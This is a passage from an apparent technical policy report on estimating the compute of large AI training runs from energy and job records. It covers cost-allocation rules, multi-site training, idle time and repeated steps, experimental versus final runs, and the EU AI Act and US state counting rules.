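*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shortcut called StepSplit. Each time the chip produces the next token for a batch, it has to read the model's weights from memory once, however many requests are in the batch. The energy for this shared work made up 11 to 90 percent of the total, depending on the workload. StepSplit divides it equally among the requests present at each step, then assigns each request the extra energy used by its own tokens. The team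 checked the results against more than 500,000 measured runs. When all requests started together, in batches of 8 to 256, StepSplit misallocated at most about 2 percent of the energy, while a token rule that weighted output tokens more heavily misallocated 7 to 31 percent.

JouleShare subtracts the chip's idle power before dividing the energy, but StepSplit includes the idle power drawn while the chip is serving requests, which makes up 24 to 46 percent of StepSplit's total. Neither study examined training, so their error rates can't be applied to a training run's share of a building's energy. However, they show that a simple rule can give results far from the Shapley value even when the total is measured precisely.

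The StepSplit experiments also show why even a perfect Shapley value is a poor measure of computation. StepSplit ran the same 32 requests first in a batch of their own and then in a batch of 256. Their fair shares of energy fell to between 29 and 86 percent of the original values because more requests were sharing the energy used to read the weights. Similarly, a training run's Shapley value could fall because another team had started using the cluster, even if the run performed just as many operations.

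### Accounts and operations

Allocation rules have advantages for an auditor. Charges under Google's rule add up to the measured total, so energy removed from one user's account must appear in another's. The operator applies the same formulas to everyone, and an auditor with the same records can repeat the calculation. Consultants Google engaged concluded that the method was a "reasonable and appropriate" way to allocate emissions, according to the product page for Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint*. They reviewed the method but not the data. According to the documentation, no third party has verified or assured the figures customers receive.

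Google's rule assumes that whoever reserves capacity should be charged for keeping it ready. This is a sensible way to divide costs, but it doesn't estimate the energy used by a run's computation, because the charge also depends on whether the run holds reservations. If the training run in the 16-megawatt cluster had held all the reservations while doing the same work, the rule would have charged it 8 megawatts by day and 9 at night, or 204 megawatt-hours a day, which is 3.4 times its charge as a non-priority user. A developer could therefore reduce the energy in its account by more than two thirds by having another team hold the reservations.

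Schneider and Mattia present the method as an accounting approach, not as a measurement of cause. They suggest complementing it with estimates of what each user causes and checking its rules against direct measurements of individual products.

An inspector who needs an upper limit on a run's energy can charge the run for all of the cluster's idle power, although this rule would be unacceptable for billing. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes an energy display for a research institute's shared machines that shows users their consumption calculated in two ways, one with the baseline (idle) power divided among jobs by running time and one with the full baseline charged to every job. In the 16-megawatt cluster, charges under the second method would add up to 20 megawatts by day, although the meter shows only 14. But the run could not have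 used more than its own dynamic power plus all of the idle power, so 204 megawatt-hours a day is a safe maximum if the records of processor use are correct. At the assumed efficiency, this corresponds to 2.0×10^25 FLOP over 90 days, compared with 3.0×10^25 for the whole cluster.

The records behind an allocation are therefore more useful to an inspector than the allocation itself. Measured power, idle power and processor use are observations, and an inspector who has them can choose a cautious allocation rule or match the dynamic energy with an efficiency figure that also excludes idle power. If the operator hands over only the final allocation, the inspector cannot tell how much of it was measured and how much was derived from a reservation or an internal price.

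### Machines with one owner

Most large training runs probably avoid the problem of shared machines. Schneider and Mattia report that nearly all of Google's machine-learning machines are dedicated, so both the idle and dynamic power of each machine are usually assigned to a single user. In those cases the operator doesn't have to divide a machine's power, and the 2.2-fold range disappears.

However, the owner is still a group rather than a run. One of the paper's examples, a group called ML Infrastructure, could operate machines for training, inference and research at the same time. Suppose such a group's machines draw 60 of the 83 megawatts of IT power in the 100-megawatt example facility. Knowing the group's share lowers the upper limit for any run on those machines from 1.9×10^26 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP. To lower it further, an inspector has to know which of the machines worked on the run, and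 when.

Google has linked jobs to machines in this way for inference. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed the models behind the Gemini assistant, matched them to job and machine identifiers, and measured the power supplies of those machines. The typical text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips accounted for 58 percent of this, the host computers' processors and memory for 25 percent, idle machines for 10 percent, and cooling and other overhead for 8 percent. A narrower method that counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centers gave 0.10 watt-hours.

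Elsworth and colleagues left training to future work, but the same calculation would apply to it. Without the overhead, it is:

run's IT energy = the sum, over all machines and hours, of average power × time assigned to the run

If job records showed that the run occupied machines drawing 40 megawatts for the full 90 days, the formula would give 86.4 GWh, or 9.3×10^25 FLOP at the assumed efficiency. Such records raise the lower limit from zero and bring the upper limit down towards the same figure. The run's total would still include energy the machines used while their chips were idle during those hours. The result also depends on the operator labelling jobs correctly. A meter on the building can confirm the total for all the machines, but it would not reveal a training job listed as inference.

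Some NVIDIA chips can be divided into as many as seven partitions, each running a different job, so several users can share one chip. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) found that running seven identical tasks together on a partitioned chip used 63 percent as much energy as running them one after another, on average across the programs tested. The partitions share one power supply, so a sensor on the chip cannot measure each one's power separately, and a busy partition can slow the others by using up the power limit. Partitioning is meant for jobs too small to fill a chip, and a training run near the legal thresholds would fill thousands of chips.

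### Runs in several buildings

Dividing a building's power correctly gives only the energy a run used in that building, and developers have been spreading large runs over several data centers for years. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest one on chips in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several groups of 8,960 chips, also in multiple data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example and notes that the distances between the sites are not public.

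These runs use data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the training data, and the sites combine their results before the next step. A meter at one site records only that site's share of the run's energy. Suppose a run draws 2.5 megawatts of IT power in each of three buildings for 90 days. Each building accounts for 5.8×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, but the whole run reaches 1.7×10^25.

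The inspector therefore cannot use one building's upper limit for the whole run without knowing that no other site took part. A lower limit from one building still holds, because other sites can only add to the total. With a complete list of sites, the inspector can add up the sites' upper limits and, separately, their lower limits to get limits for the whole run.

The need for fast connections used to confine such runs to neighboring buildings, but this is changing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Epoch AI estimates that communication would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. NVIDIA has already tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across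 two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because distant sites make a run more complicated and less reliable.

Other methods need much less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a system in which separate groups of chips, called learners, train their own copies of a model and exchange updates through a central program without waiting for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over ordinary internet links. Runs can also cross national borders. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small model on public supercomputers in Finland, the United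 States and the Netherlands. An inspector would have needed records from three operators to add up its energy.

Sites may also do different kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a setup in which one data center updated the model's weights while a second generated the answers. A meter at the first data center would miss the energy used at the second.

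Job records can be used to combine a run's energy across sites. Google records each user's energy separately for each cluster, so it can add up a group's energy across buildings. With job identifiers, it could do the same for a run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner regularly sends the central program a count of the tokens it has processed. Copies of the same model need about the same number of operations per token, so an operator who kept these counts could calculate each site's share of the compute. If a building's learners had processed a fifth of the tokens and an inspector estimated 2×10^24 FLOP from the building's energy records, the whole run would come to about 10^25 FLOP. Only a fifth of that total would be based on the inspector's measurements, and the rest would depend on the developer's token counts.

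## How much of a run's own energy goes to idle chips, failures and repeated work?

Job records can show which machines a run occupied and for how long, but some of the electricity those machines use does not contribute to training the model. Chips wait for one another, sit idle while a failed part is out of service, and repeat work lost in the failure. A run may also keep spare machines switched on or leave its machines idle between jobs.

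Developers often report these losses in terms of useful training time, the fraction of a run's elapsed time in which the model made progress. This fraction does not translate directly into energy because an idle chip draws perhaps a quarter of its working power, while a chip repeating a step draws full power and performs real operations without advancing the run.

### BLOOM's energy split

An early measurement comes from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international research project trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Training took 118 days and used an average of 384 NVIDIA A100 chips in 48 servers. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) compared the power use of this part of the supercomputer with the servers off but the network, storage and cooling on, with the servers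 on but idle, and with the servers training BLOOM.

| Component | Power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (servers off) | 27 kW | 13.5% |
| Idle (added by switching the servers on) | 64 kW | 32% |
| Dynamic (added by training) | 109 kW | 54.5% |
| Total | 200 kW | 100% |

The 64 kilowatts are the base draw of servers that were busy training, so the split does not show how much time BLOOM lost to failures. A compute estimate that uses an efficiency figure for whole servers has to include this base draw, or it would be 37 percent too low.

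The energy totals for the whole run are less reliable than the power measurements. Luccioni and colleagues could not track the chips' power throughout, so they multiplied 1.08 million chip-hours by the rated 400 watts to get 433 megawatt-hours of "dynamic" energy. Rated power already includes a chip's idle draw, but they then added 257 megawatt-hours for idle servers and infrastructure, for a total of 690. The measured 200 kilowatts over the same hours would give only about 564 megawatt-hours.

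*BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper on the model, attributes 45 metric tons of carbon dioxide to idle consumption, about three times the 14.6 tons that Luccioni and colleagues give. Both sources put emissions from training energy at about 25 tons. An inspector who receives a figure for idle energy therefore needs to know how the operator defined and measured it.

### Waiting and restarting

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that the chips exchange results at every step and none can move on until the slowest has finished. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, describes how one slow chip can hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. *TrainMover* (2024), which presents a system for continuing training through interruptions, cites a finding that competing programs and network faults can slow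 training by about 35 percent on average. The job still counts as running during such a slowdown, so useful training time may not reflect it. The slowdown does reduce the operations per joule, so an inspector has to allow for it in the efficiency figure.

When a chip fails outright, the others stall at the next data exchange and their power draw drops together. During the training of Llama 3, simultaneous changes like this changed the data center's power draw by tens of megawatts. Frequent meter readings would show the drop, but a monthly total would not.

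Stalls can last a long time if nobody notices them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stalled job may produce no error message until its communication software times out after 30 or 60 minutes. ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one stall by hand.

A waiting chip also draws somewhat more power than one with no job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a few of the chip's processing units, which keep checking whether data has arrived. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports chip power measured during the development of the Olmo 3 language models. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the chips that updated the weights spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for other chips to generate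 answers. They averaged 130 to 220 watts, compared with 620 to 649 watts during the main training stage.

A quarter of full power is therefore a reasonable round figure for a waiting chip, and it is close to the 23 percent for the whole Brookhaven server. The figure would be too low if the operator ran dummy calculations on waiting chips to keep the site's power steady, because metered power might then not drop at all.

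Once the software has found the fault, the job has to restart. Salpekar and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, timed each stage:

- Handing all the chips back to the scheduler and requesting them again could take five minutes. Keeping a few spares ready avoided most of this delay.
- Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them, but about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- The first training step could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

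The software also has to load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other data needed to resume training. Altogether, a restart took up to 10 minutes with about 100,000 chips. Tests at this scale were too expensive to repeat, so the team could not average out the variation.

Some newer systems avoid stopping the whole run when chips fail. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's software drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest at about 97 percent of normal speed. The run loses tens of seconds per interruption instead of 10 minutes or more. A meter shows a brief drop in power, then a slightly lower level, which would be easy to miss among other loads.

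### Repeated steps

After a restart, the model is back in the state it was in at the last checkpoint, and the chips must redo every step since then. If failures come at random, a run loses half a checkpoint interval each time on average:

fraction of time spent repeating ≈ checkpoint interval ÷ (2 × average time between failures)

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes, or 100 steps, as typical intervals between saves. A run that failed every 2.8 hours and saved every 30 minutes would spend about 9 percent of its time repeating steps. Saving every 5 minutes would reduce that to 1.5 percent. ByteDance's system can save after every step, with copies in the memory of other machines, and this slows training by less than 1 percent.

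*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports a similar improvement between two runs. The earlier run lost substantial progress each time it went back to a checkpoint. A month later, the developers trained a 123-billion-parameter model and lost less progress to restarts. In that run, they saved checkpoints more often and also saved before deliberate stops.

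Repeated steps look the same as new ones at the meter because the chips do the same work at the same power. The repeats are visible in the job's log, where the step number jumps back after a restart.

Some steps are repeated even when nothing has failed. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps after changing the code, to check that the new version produces the same results. Google's software immediately repeats any step with suspicious results, in case a faulty chip has corrupted the data without causing an error message. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps for this reason during the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault. *Gemini 2.5* reports that repeats of all kinds, including those made to debug the model, accounted for around 4.5 percent of the steps computed.

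Separately from these losses, many runs deliberately recompute intermediate results within a step to save memory, and developers abandon some runs entirely. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that debugging and failed runs together took almost 14 percent of the compute behind Moshi, a speech model.

### Spare machines and gaps between jobs

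A few spare machines can protect a very large run. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough in reserve to cover 99 percent of cases. That came to four spares for a job on 1,024 machines and two for a job on 128. The spares wait in a low-power sleep mode, so their energy use is negligible compared with the run's.

Google can hold a larger share of its chips in reserve. Its Ironwood system contains 9,216 chips in 144 blocks of 64. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) explains that four jobs of a popular size, about 2,000 chips each, fill 128 blocks and leave 16 as spares. If all 16 stood idle at a quarter of full power, they would use about 3 percent of the system's energy. They could use more, because Google runs tests on idle and standby machines to find hidden faults, as *Gemini* describes.

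Healthy machines can also be removed from a run. When ByteDance's system cannot locate a fault precisely, it may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are usually faulty. Engineers may then stress-test healthy machines, which uses power and performs operations but does not train the model.

Idle spare chips add a small, steady load at the meter that continues when the run stops. An inspector can subtract this load if the operator lists the spares and their power draw. If a spare runs another job, that energy belongs to the other job.

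Long runs often consist of many separate jobs, and machines may stand idle between them. ByteDance reports that one model's training run on 1,000 chips had 28 segments in ten days. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, describes two causes of such gaps. After each error, someone had to submit a new job by hand. Once the cluster opened to other users, the job also had to wait in a queue until enough machines were free.

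Whether the energy used in a gap belongs to the run depends on who held the machines. If they stayed reserved and idle, the meter would show low power for a long period. If other users took them, power could remain high throughout the gap, and an inspector who attributed the whole calendar period to the run would overstate its compute, so the job records need to include the start and end of every segment. The Salamandra team reports effective training times of 36 days for its 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for its 7-billion-parameter model, and notes that the real time was slightly longer.

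### Useful training time in large runs

Failures have become more frequent as runs have grown. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that BLOOM lost one or two chips a week and that Meta's OPT, which trained on 992 chips, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks.

Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,384 H100 chips and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven interruptions were planned, for maintenance or changes to the run, and about 78 percent of the rest had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. More than 90 percent of the time still went to useful training, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average. Software helped by handling all but three interruptions without significant manual work.

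More recent reports give similar or higher percentages:

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Reported percentage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | More than 90% |
| ByteDance model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | 175 in three months | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Recurring job at Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |

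These percentages do not all measure the same thing. ByteDance counts repeated steps as lost time, whereas Google's 93.4 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing, including repeated steps. Removing the 4.5 percent of steps that were repeats leaves about 89 percent. Jouppi and colleagues report 93 percent as this run's "goodput", which they define as the rate of effective training progress, but 89 percent would be closer to that definition. They also report 97 percent for the first Gemini model.

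The lowest figure is a projection for a system that Meta decided against. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes. If every failure stopped all the chips for 10 minutes, 8 minutes in 18 would remain for training, or 44 percent. Their alternative divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the others keep training, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80 percent.

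The 44 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-chip job, a run on 100,000 chips in servers of eight would have a failure only about every 50 minutes, and the same 10-minute stall would leave 80 percent of the time for training even without the new system. However, the projection leaves out repeated steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, a run that trained for only 8 minutes between failures would rarely reach the next one. An inspector should not assume that a working run loses half its time, because a developer with losses that high would have strong reasons to change the system.

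### Idle time and repeated work compared

In the earlier example, the run's machines draw 40 megawatts when working. If 90 percent of its 90 days is useful, the other 10 percent could be idle time at a quarter of full power or repeated work at full power. The table compares these two cases, using the same 3×10^11 FLOP per joule as before.

| Quantity | 10% idle | 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 79.9 GWh | 86.4 GWh |
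| Energy that produced no progress | 2.2 GWh (2.7%) | 8.6 GWh (10%) |
| Compute estimated from the energy | 8.6×10^25 FLOP | 9.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Operations actually performed | 8.4×10^25 FLOP | 9.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Operations that advanced the model | 8.4×10^25 FLOP | 8.4×10^25 FLOP |

Repeated work wastes four times as much energy as idling for the same length of time. If the inspector ignores these losses, the estimate of useful compute is about 3 percent too high in the idle case and 11 percent too high in the repeated-work case.

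In the Gemini 2.5 run, chips spent 6.6 percent of the time not computing and about 4.2 percent repeating steps. If idle chips drew a quarter as much power as computing ones, idle time would account for 1.7 percent of the run's energy and repeated steps for 4.4 percent, more than twice as much despite taking less time. An estimate that ignored both losses would overstate the energy used for useful compute by nearly 7 percent.

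These corrections assume that the efficiency figure covers only the time when the machines are working. If a developer supplies an average for the whole run, including stalls, correcting for idle time would count that loss twice.

An inspector who ignores idle time still gets a valid upper limit on operations, although records of stalls would lower it by a few percent. For a lower limit, the inspector has to subtract idle energy before converting the rest to compute. The inspector should count repeated steps in both limits if the rule concerns operations performed, and exclude them only if it concerns training progress.

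The distinction could matter near a legal threshold. Suppose a developer calculates from a model's size and training data that training required 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. If a tenth of the steps in the run were repeats, the chips performed 1.06×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. An estimate from the run's energy would include the repeats. An inspector who found this gap would therefore need to check the restart logs before treating it as undeclared work.

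## Which experiments, failed runs and generated data count as part of the run?

A meter on a developer's cluster records the energy used by a whole development program. Before the main run, researchers test ideas on small models, start runs that they later abandon, and generate training data. Afterward, they train the model further and evaluate it. All of this can happen on the same chips, but a claim about training compute usually concerns one finished model, so someone has to decide which jobs count toward that model.

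Developers have no agreed rule for what to count. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, treat the final run as the minimum. They suggest that developers also report a multiplier, the project's total chip-hours divided by those of the final run. In their examples, the multiplier is 2 to 3 for familiar kinds of model and as high as 25 for new ones. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that energy figures from different developers are comparable only if they cover the same stages of a model's life.

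### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Morrison and colleagues recorded the work behind all four models, including experiments and failed runs. They measured the chips' power several times a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and IT equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The data-center totals are therefore estimates based on measured chip power.

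The models went through several stages:

- Pretraining taught the model to predict text, using about 6 trillion tokens.
- Mid-training continued this on smaller, carefully chosen data and included practice with long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning had the model imitate example answers.
- Preference optimization taught it to favor the better of two answers.
- Reinforcement learning had it attempt problems and learn from its scores.

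At every stage, the team ran experiments before settling on a final version:

| Stage | Total chip-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
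| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours and 80.9 percent of the chips' energy. Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large compared with the tests before them. The team found a development share of only about 50 percent for its earlier models. It attributes the increase to the longer series of stages, each with its own settings and data to test.

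The final runs used about 1.95 GWh at the data center, while all the work on the cluster used about 10.3 GWh. An inspector who attributed the whole amount to the final runs would overstate their energy about fivefold. The 1.95 GWh also covers four models. The 32-billion-parameter Think model and the stages it shares with the Instruct version account for 1.61 GWh, so a compute claim about that model alone would cover less than a sixth of the cluster's energy.

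Whether a run counts as final or as an experiment sometimes depends only on what the developer does with the result. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model twice at different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Each run used about 12.4 megawatt-hours. The team then merged the two sets of weights, so both runs count as final. If it had kept only the better model, the other run would have counted as an experiment, even though it would have used the same amount of energy.

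Data generation is missing from the table because it took place on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips. The team used it to write training examples and to remove problems that were too easy for the model to learn from. This took 4.87 million chip-hours at an average of 200 watts per chip, compared with about 600 watts for an H100 doing similar work. The study's emissions figure implies that data generation used about 2.0 GWh, slightly more than all the final runs together, and a meter only on the Texas cluster would not have recorded this work.

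### Moshi

Final training made up a much smaller share of the work behind Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters. Kyutai, a French laboratory, developed it over nine months and shared its logs with López-Rauhut and colleagues. The logs cover 3,534 runs. For the text model at Moshi's core, called Helium, Kyutai supplied only totals. The researchers multiplied each run's duration by its number of chips, then sorted the compute by purpose:

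| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | Less than 4% |

A run counted as failed if the resulting model performed too badly to help the developers choose settings. Of the logged runs, 1,472 (42 percent) failed, but Kyutai had quickly canceled most of them. Only four of the failed runs used more than a year of chip time, compared with 13 of the 80 ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to measure its effect.

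The ablations and safety analyses used about three times as much compute as final training, and most of that use came after the final model was finished. An inspector therefore can't isolate the final run by taking the meter readings up to the day training ended and treating later energy use as inference.

The final run's share also varied widely among Moshi's parts, from 15.5 percent for Helium to 3.9 percent for the main model's pretraining and 0.9 percent for the tokenizer, which converts sound into units the model can process. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how new each part was. Other developers had already published a great deal about training text models, so Helium mostly needed tuning, but Kyutai had to work out how to build the speech components. Another component, a variant of the main model that generated spoken training data, used 8 to 11 percent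 of its compute on final runs because much of the design work was already done.

The team estimated that the whole project used about 5 GWh, assuming that the chips ran at 95 percent of their rated power. The chips probably drew less power during debugging and early experiments, so that work's share of the energy may be smaller than its share of chip time.

The final run's share is low for Moshi partly because the project's records are unusually complete. Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to draw on, whereas an established developer can reuse past work whose compute isn't counted toward the new model. Even published shares for the same project differ. López-Rauhut and colleagues put BLOOM's final run at 31 percent of the compute, counting only work on the cluster that trained the final model, while Bashir and colleagues give 37 percent of emissions.

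An inspector could cover most of the compute by examining only the largest jobs. Excluding Helium, 13 percent of Moshi's runs used 89 percent of the compute, and 19 runs used 30 percent. However, the large jobs included ablations as well as final runs, so the inspector could not determine a job's purpose from its size.

### Larger companies

Large AI companies rarely publish accounts as detailed as these, but their spending gives a rough idea. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research budgets for computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

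| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute by an assumed chip speed and multiplied the result by an assumed rental price. These estimates have wide margins of error. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute is very uncertain, and leaving out that model's family reduces the company's share to about 12 percent.

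The OpenAI figure relies on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI, those reports listed $3 billion for "training" compute and a further sum for research. Final runs cost about $0.5 billion, so most of the "training" money went to something other than final runs.

Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of energy than of spending, and a still larger share of floating-point operations, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. A rented chip that sits idle between experiments costs as much as a busy one but draws about a quarter of the power.

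Final runs' share of one building's energy can also differ greatly from the company-wide average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. A run near the top of those ranges would use the full capacity of the 100-megawatt example facility for the whole 90 days. In another quarter, the same building might run only experiments. Across all of a company's sites, final runs' share would be lower than in the table, because customers' queries use power too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. If final runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they would have used about 5 percent of total compute.

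### Generation inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often runs on two groups of chips. The generator produces answers, and the trainer updates the weights and sends them to the generator.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, the generator used 68,500 chip-hours in the final run and the trainer used 27,400. The generator used seven times as much energy as the trainer, because its chips ran at near full power while the trainer's spent most of their time waiting for answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Altogether, the generator accounted for 87 percent of the energy in the stages specific to this model. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the stages specific to the Instruct version.

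Morrison and colleagues describe the generator's work as functionally identical to large-scale inference. An operator who labels machines by the software they run could therefore list the generator under "inference", although the model trains directly on its answers. A machine labelled "training" can also spend part of its time on inference. In Moshi's logs, about 10 percent of the compute within training jobs went to testing the model on data it was not learning from, and some of these tests produced sample outputs for people to judge.

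A more useful record would list the purpose of each job's output and, if the output was used for training, which model was trained on it. An operator could also use it to account for servers that handle customer requests during the day and generate training data at night.

Generation also complicates the conversion from energy to compute. For common language models, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its guidelines for developers:

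C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model on 6 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the IT energy gives 2.7×10^11 FLOP per joule, close to the 3×10^11 assumed for the example facility.

Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, a third as many as training on one, because the software does not have to calculate how to change the weights. The trainer for the Think model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Generating that many would take about 1.2×10^21 FLOP, but converting the generator's energy at 3×10^11 FLOP per joule gives 7.7×10^22 FLOP, more than sixty times as much. Some of the gap comes from answers that never reached the trainer and from the extra operations that long answers need. Most of it probably comes from reading the model's weights from memory for each new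 token, which uses power but performs few operations.

An inspector who converts all the energy to compute at training efficiency still gets a safe upper limit. For a lower limit, the inspector needs to either convert the energy used to generate data at its own, much lower efficiency or leave that energy out.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission's guidelines explain what a developer should add up for the AI Act's threshold. As a general rule, developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines then deal with particular jobs:

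| Job | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research, and data-generation experiments whose results the developer discarded | No |
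| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach the new one (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. Answers generated during reinforcement learning seem to count too, since the model learns from them. But if the examples are public, the developer can leave out the computation used to generate them, because the Commission recognises that they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. For a project like Olmo 3, publishing the generated data could remove 2.0 GWh from the count, even though the metered energy would be the same.

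An abandoned run counts if a later run starts from its weights, but not if people only learned lessons from it. Kyutai initialised Moshi's main model with Helium's weights, so Helium's training would belong in Moshi's total. Helium accounted for 57 percent of the compute in Moshi's final runs, so leaving it out would more than halve the total.

Distillation creates the largest gap between metered energy and the legal total. A developer could put most of a cluster's energy into training a large model, use that model to teach a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. The energy used to train the larger model would not count towards the smaller model's total, but the energy used to generate private data with it would.

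Recomputation is a smaller gap, but it occurs within the final run. If the software recalculates every intermediate result, the chips perform up to a third more operations than the formula gives, and the developer doesn't have to count the extra operations. An estimate based on energy would include them if the efficiency figure covered everything the chips did.

These rules come from the July 2025 text of the guidelines, and the European Commission warned that the list of exclusions might change as technology evolves. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines issued in 2026, so some details may already have changed. The choice of definition can be costly for a developer, since the Commission can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

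The Commission wrote the counting rules above for the compute thresholds, not for the energy figure that the AI Act also requires developers to document, so the compute and energy figures may cover different jobs. A developer could report compute for only the final runs but energy for everything on the cluster. With Olmo 3's figures, dividing one by the other would make the chips look about five times less efficient than they were. Before comparing the two figures, an inspector needs a list of the jobs that each one covers.

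### What the American states count

California and New York both count later training as well as the original run. California's law also covers other material modifications to the model, but it does not mention generated data or failed experiments.

California differs most clearly from the EU on data that a developer generates before training. The EU's guidelines count the generation of this data if the data is private, whereas a developer in California could argue that it is not part of a training run. Generation during reinforcement learning is harder to exclude in California because the law names that stage.

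The laws may also treat work done after a model's release differently. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done before deployment, while California's law expressly covers later modifications. Bashir and colleagues point out that many developers keep updating a model while customers use it. No standard determines whether each update extends the original model or creates a new one. If every update counted as an extension, a model could pass a threshold months after its main run ended.

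California also counts integer operations, whereas the EU's threshold covers only floating-point ones. Some software uses integers to generate text more efficiently, so the same job could count toward California's total but not the EU's.

### One cluster under several definitions

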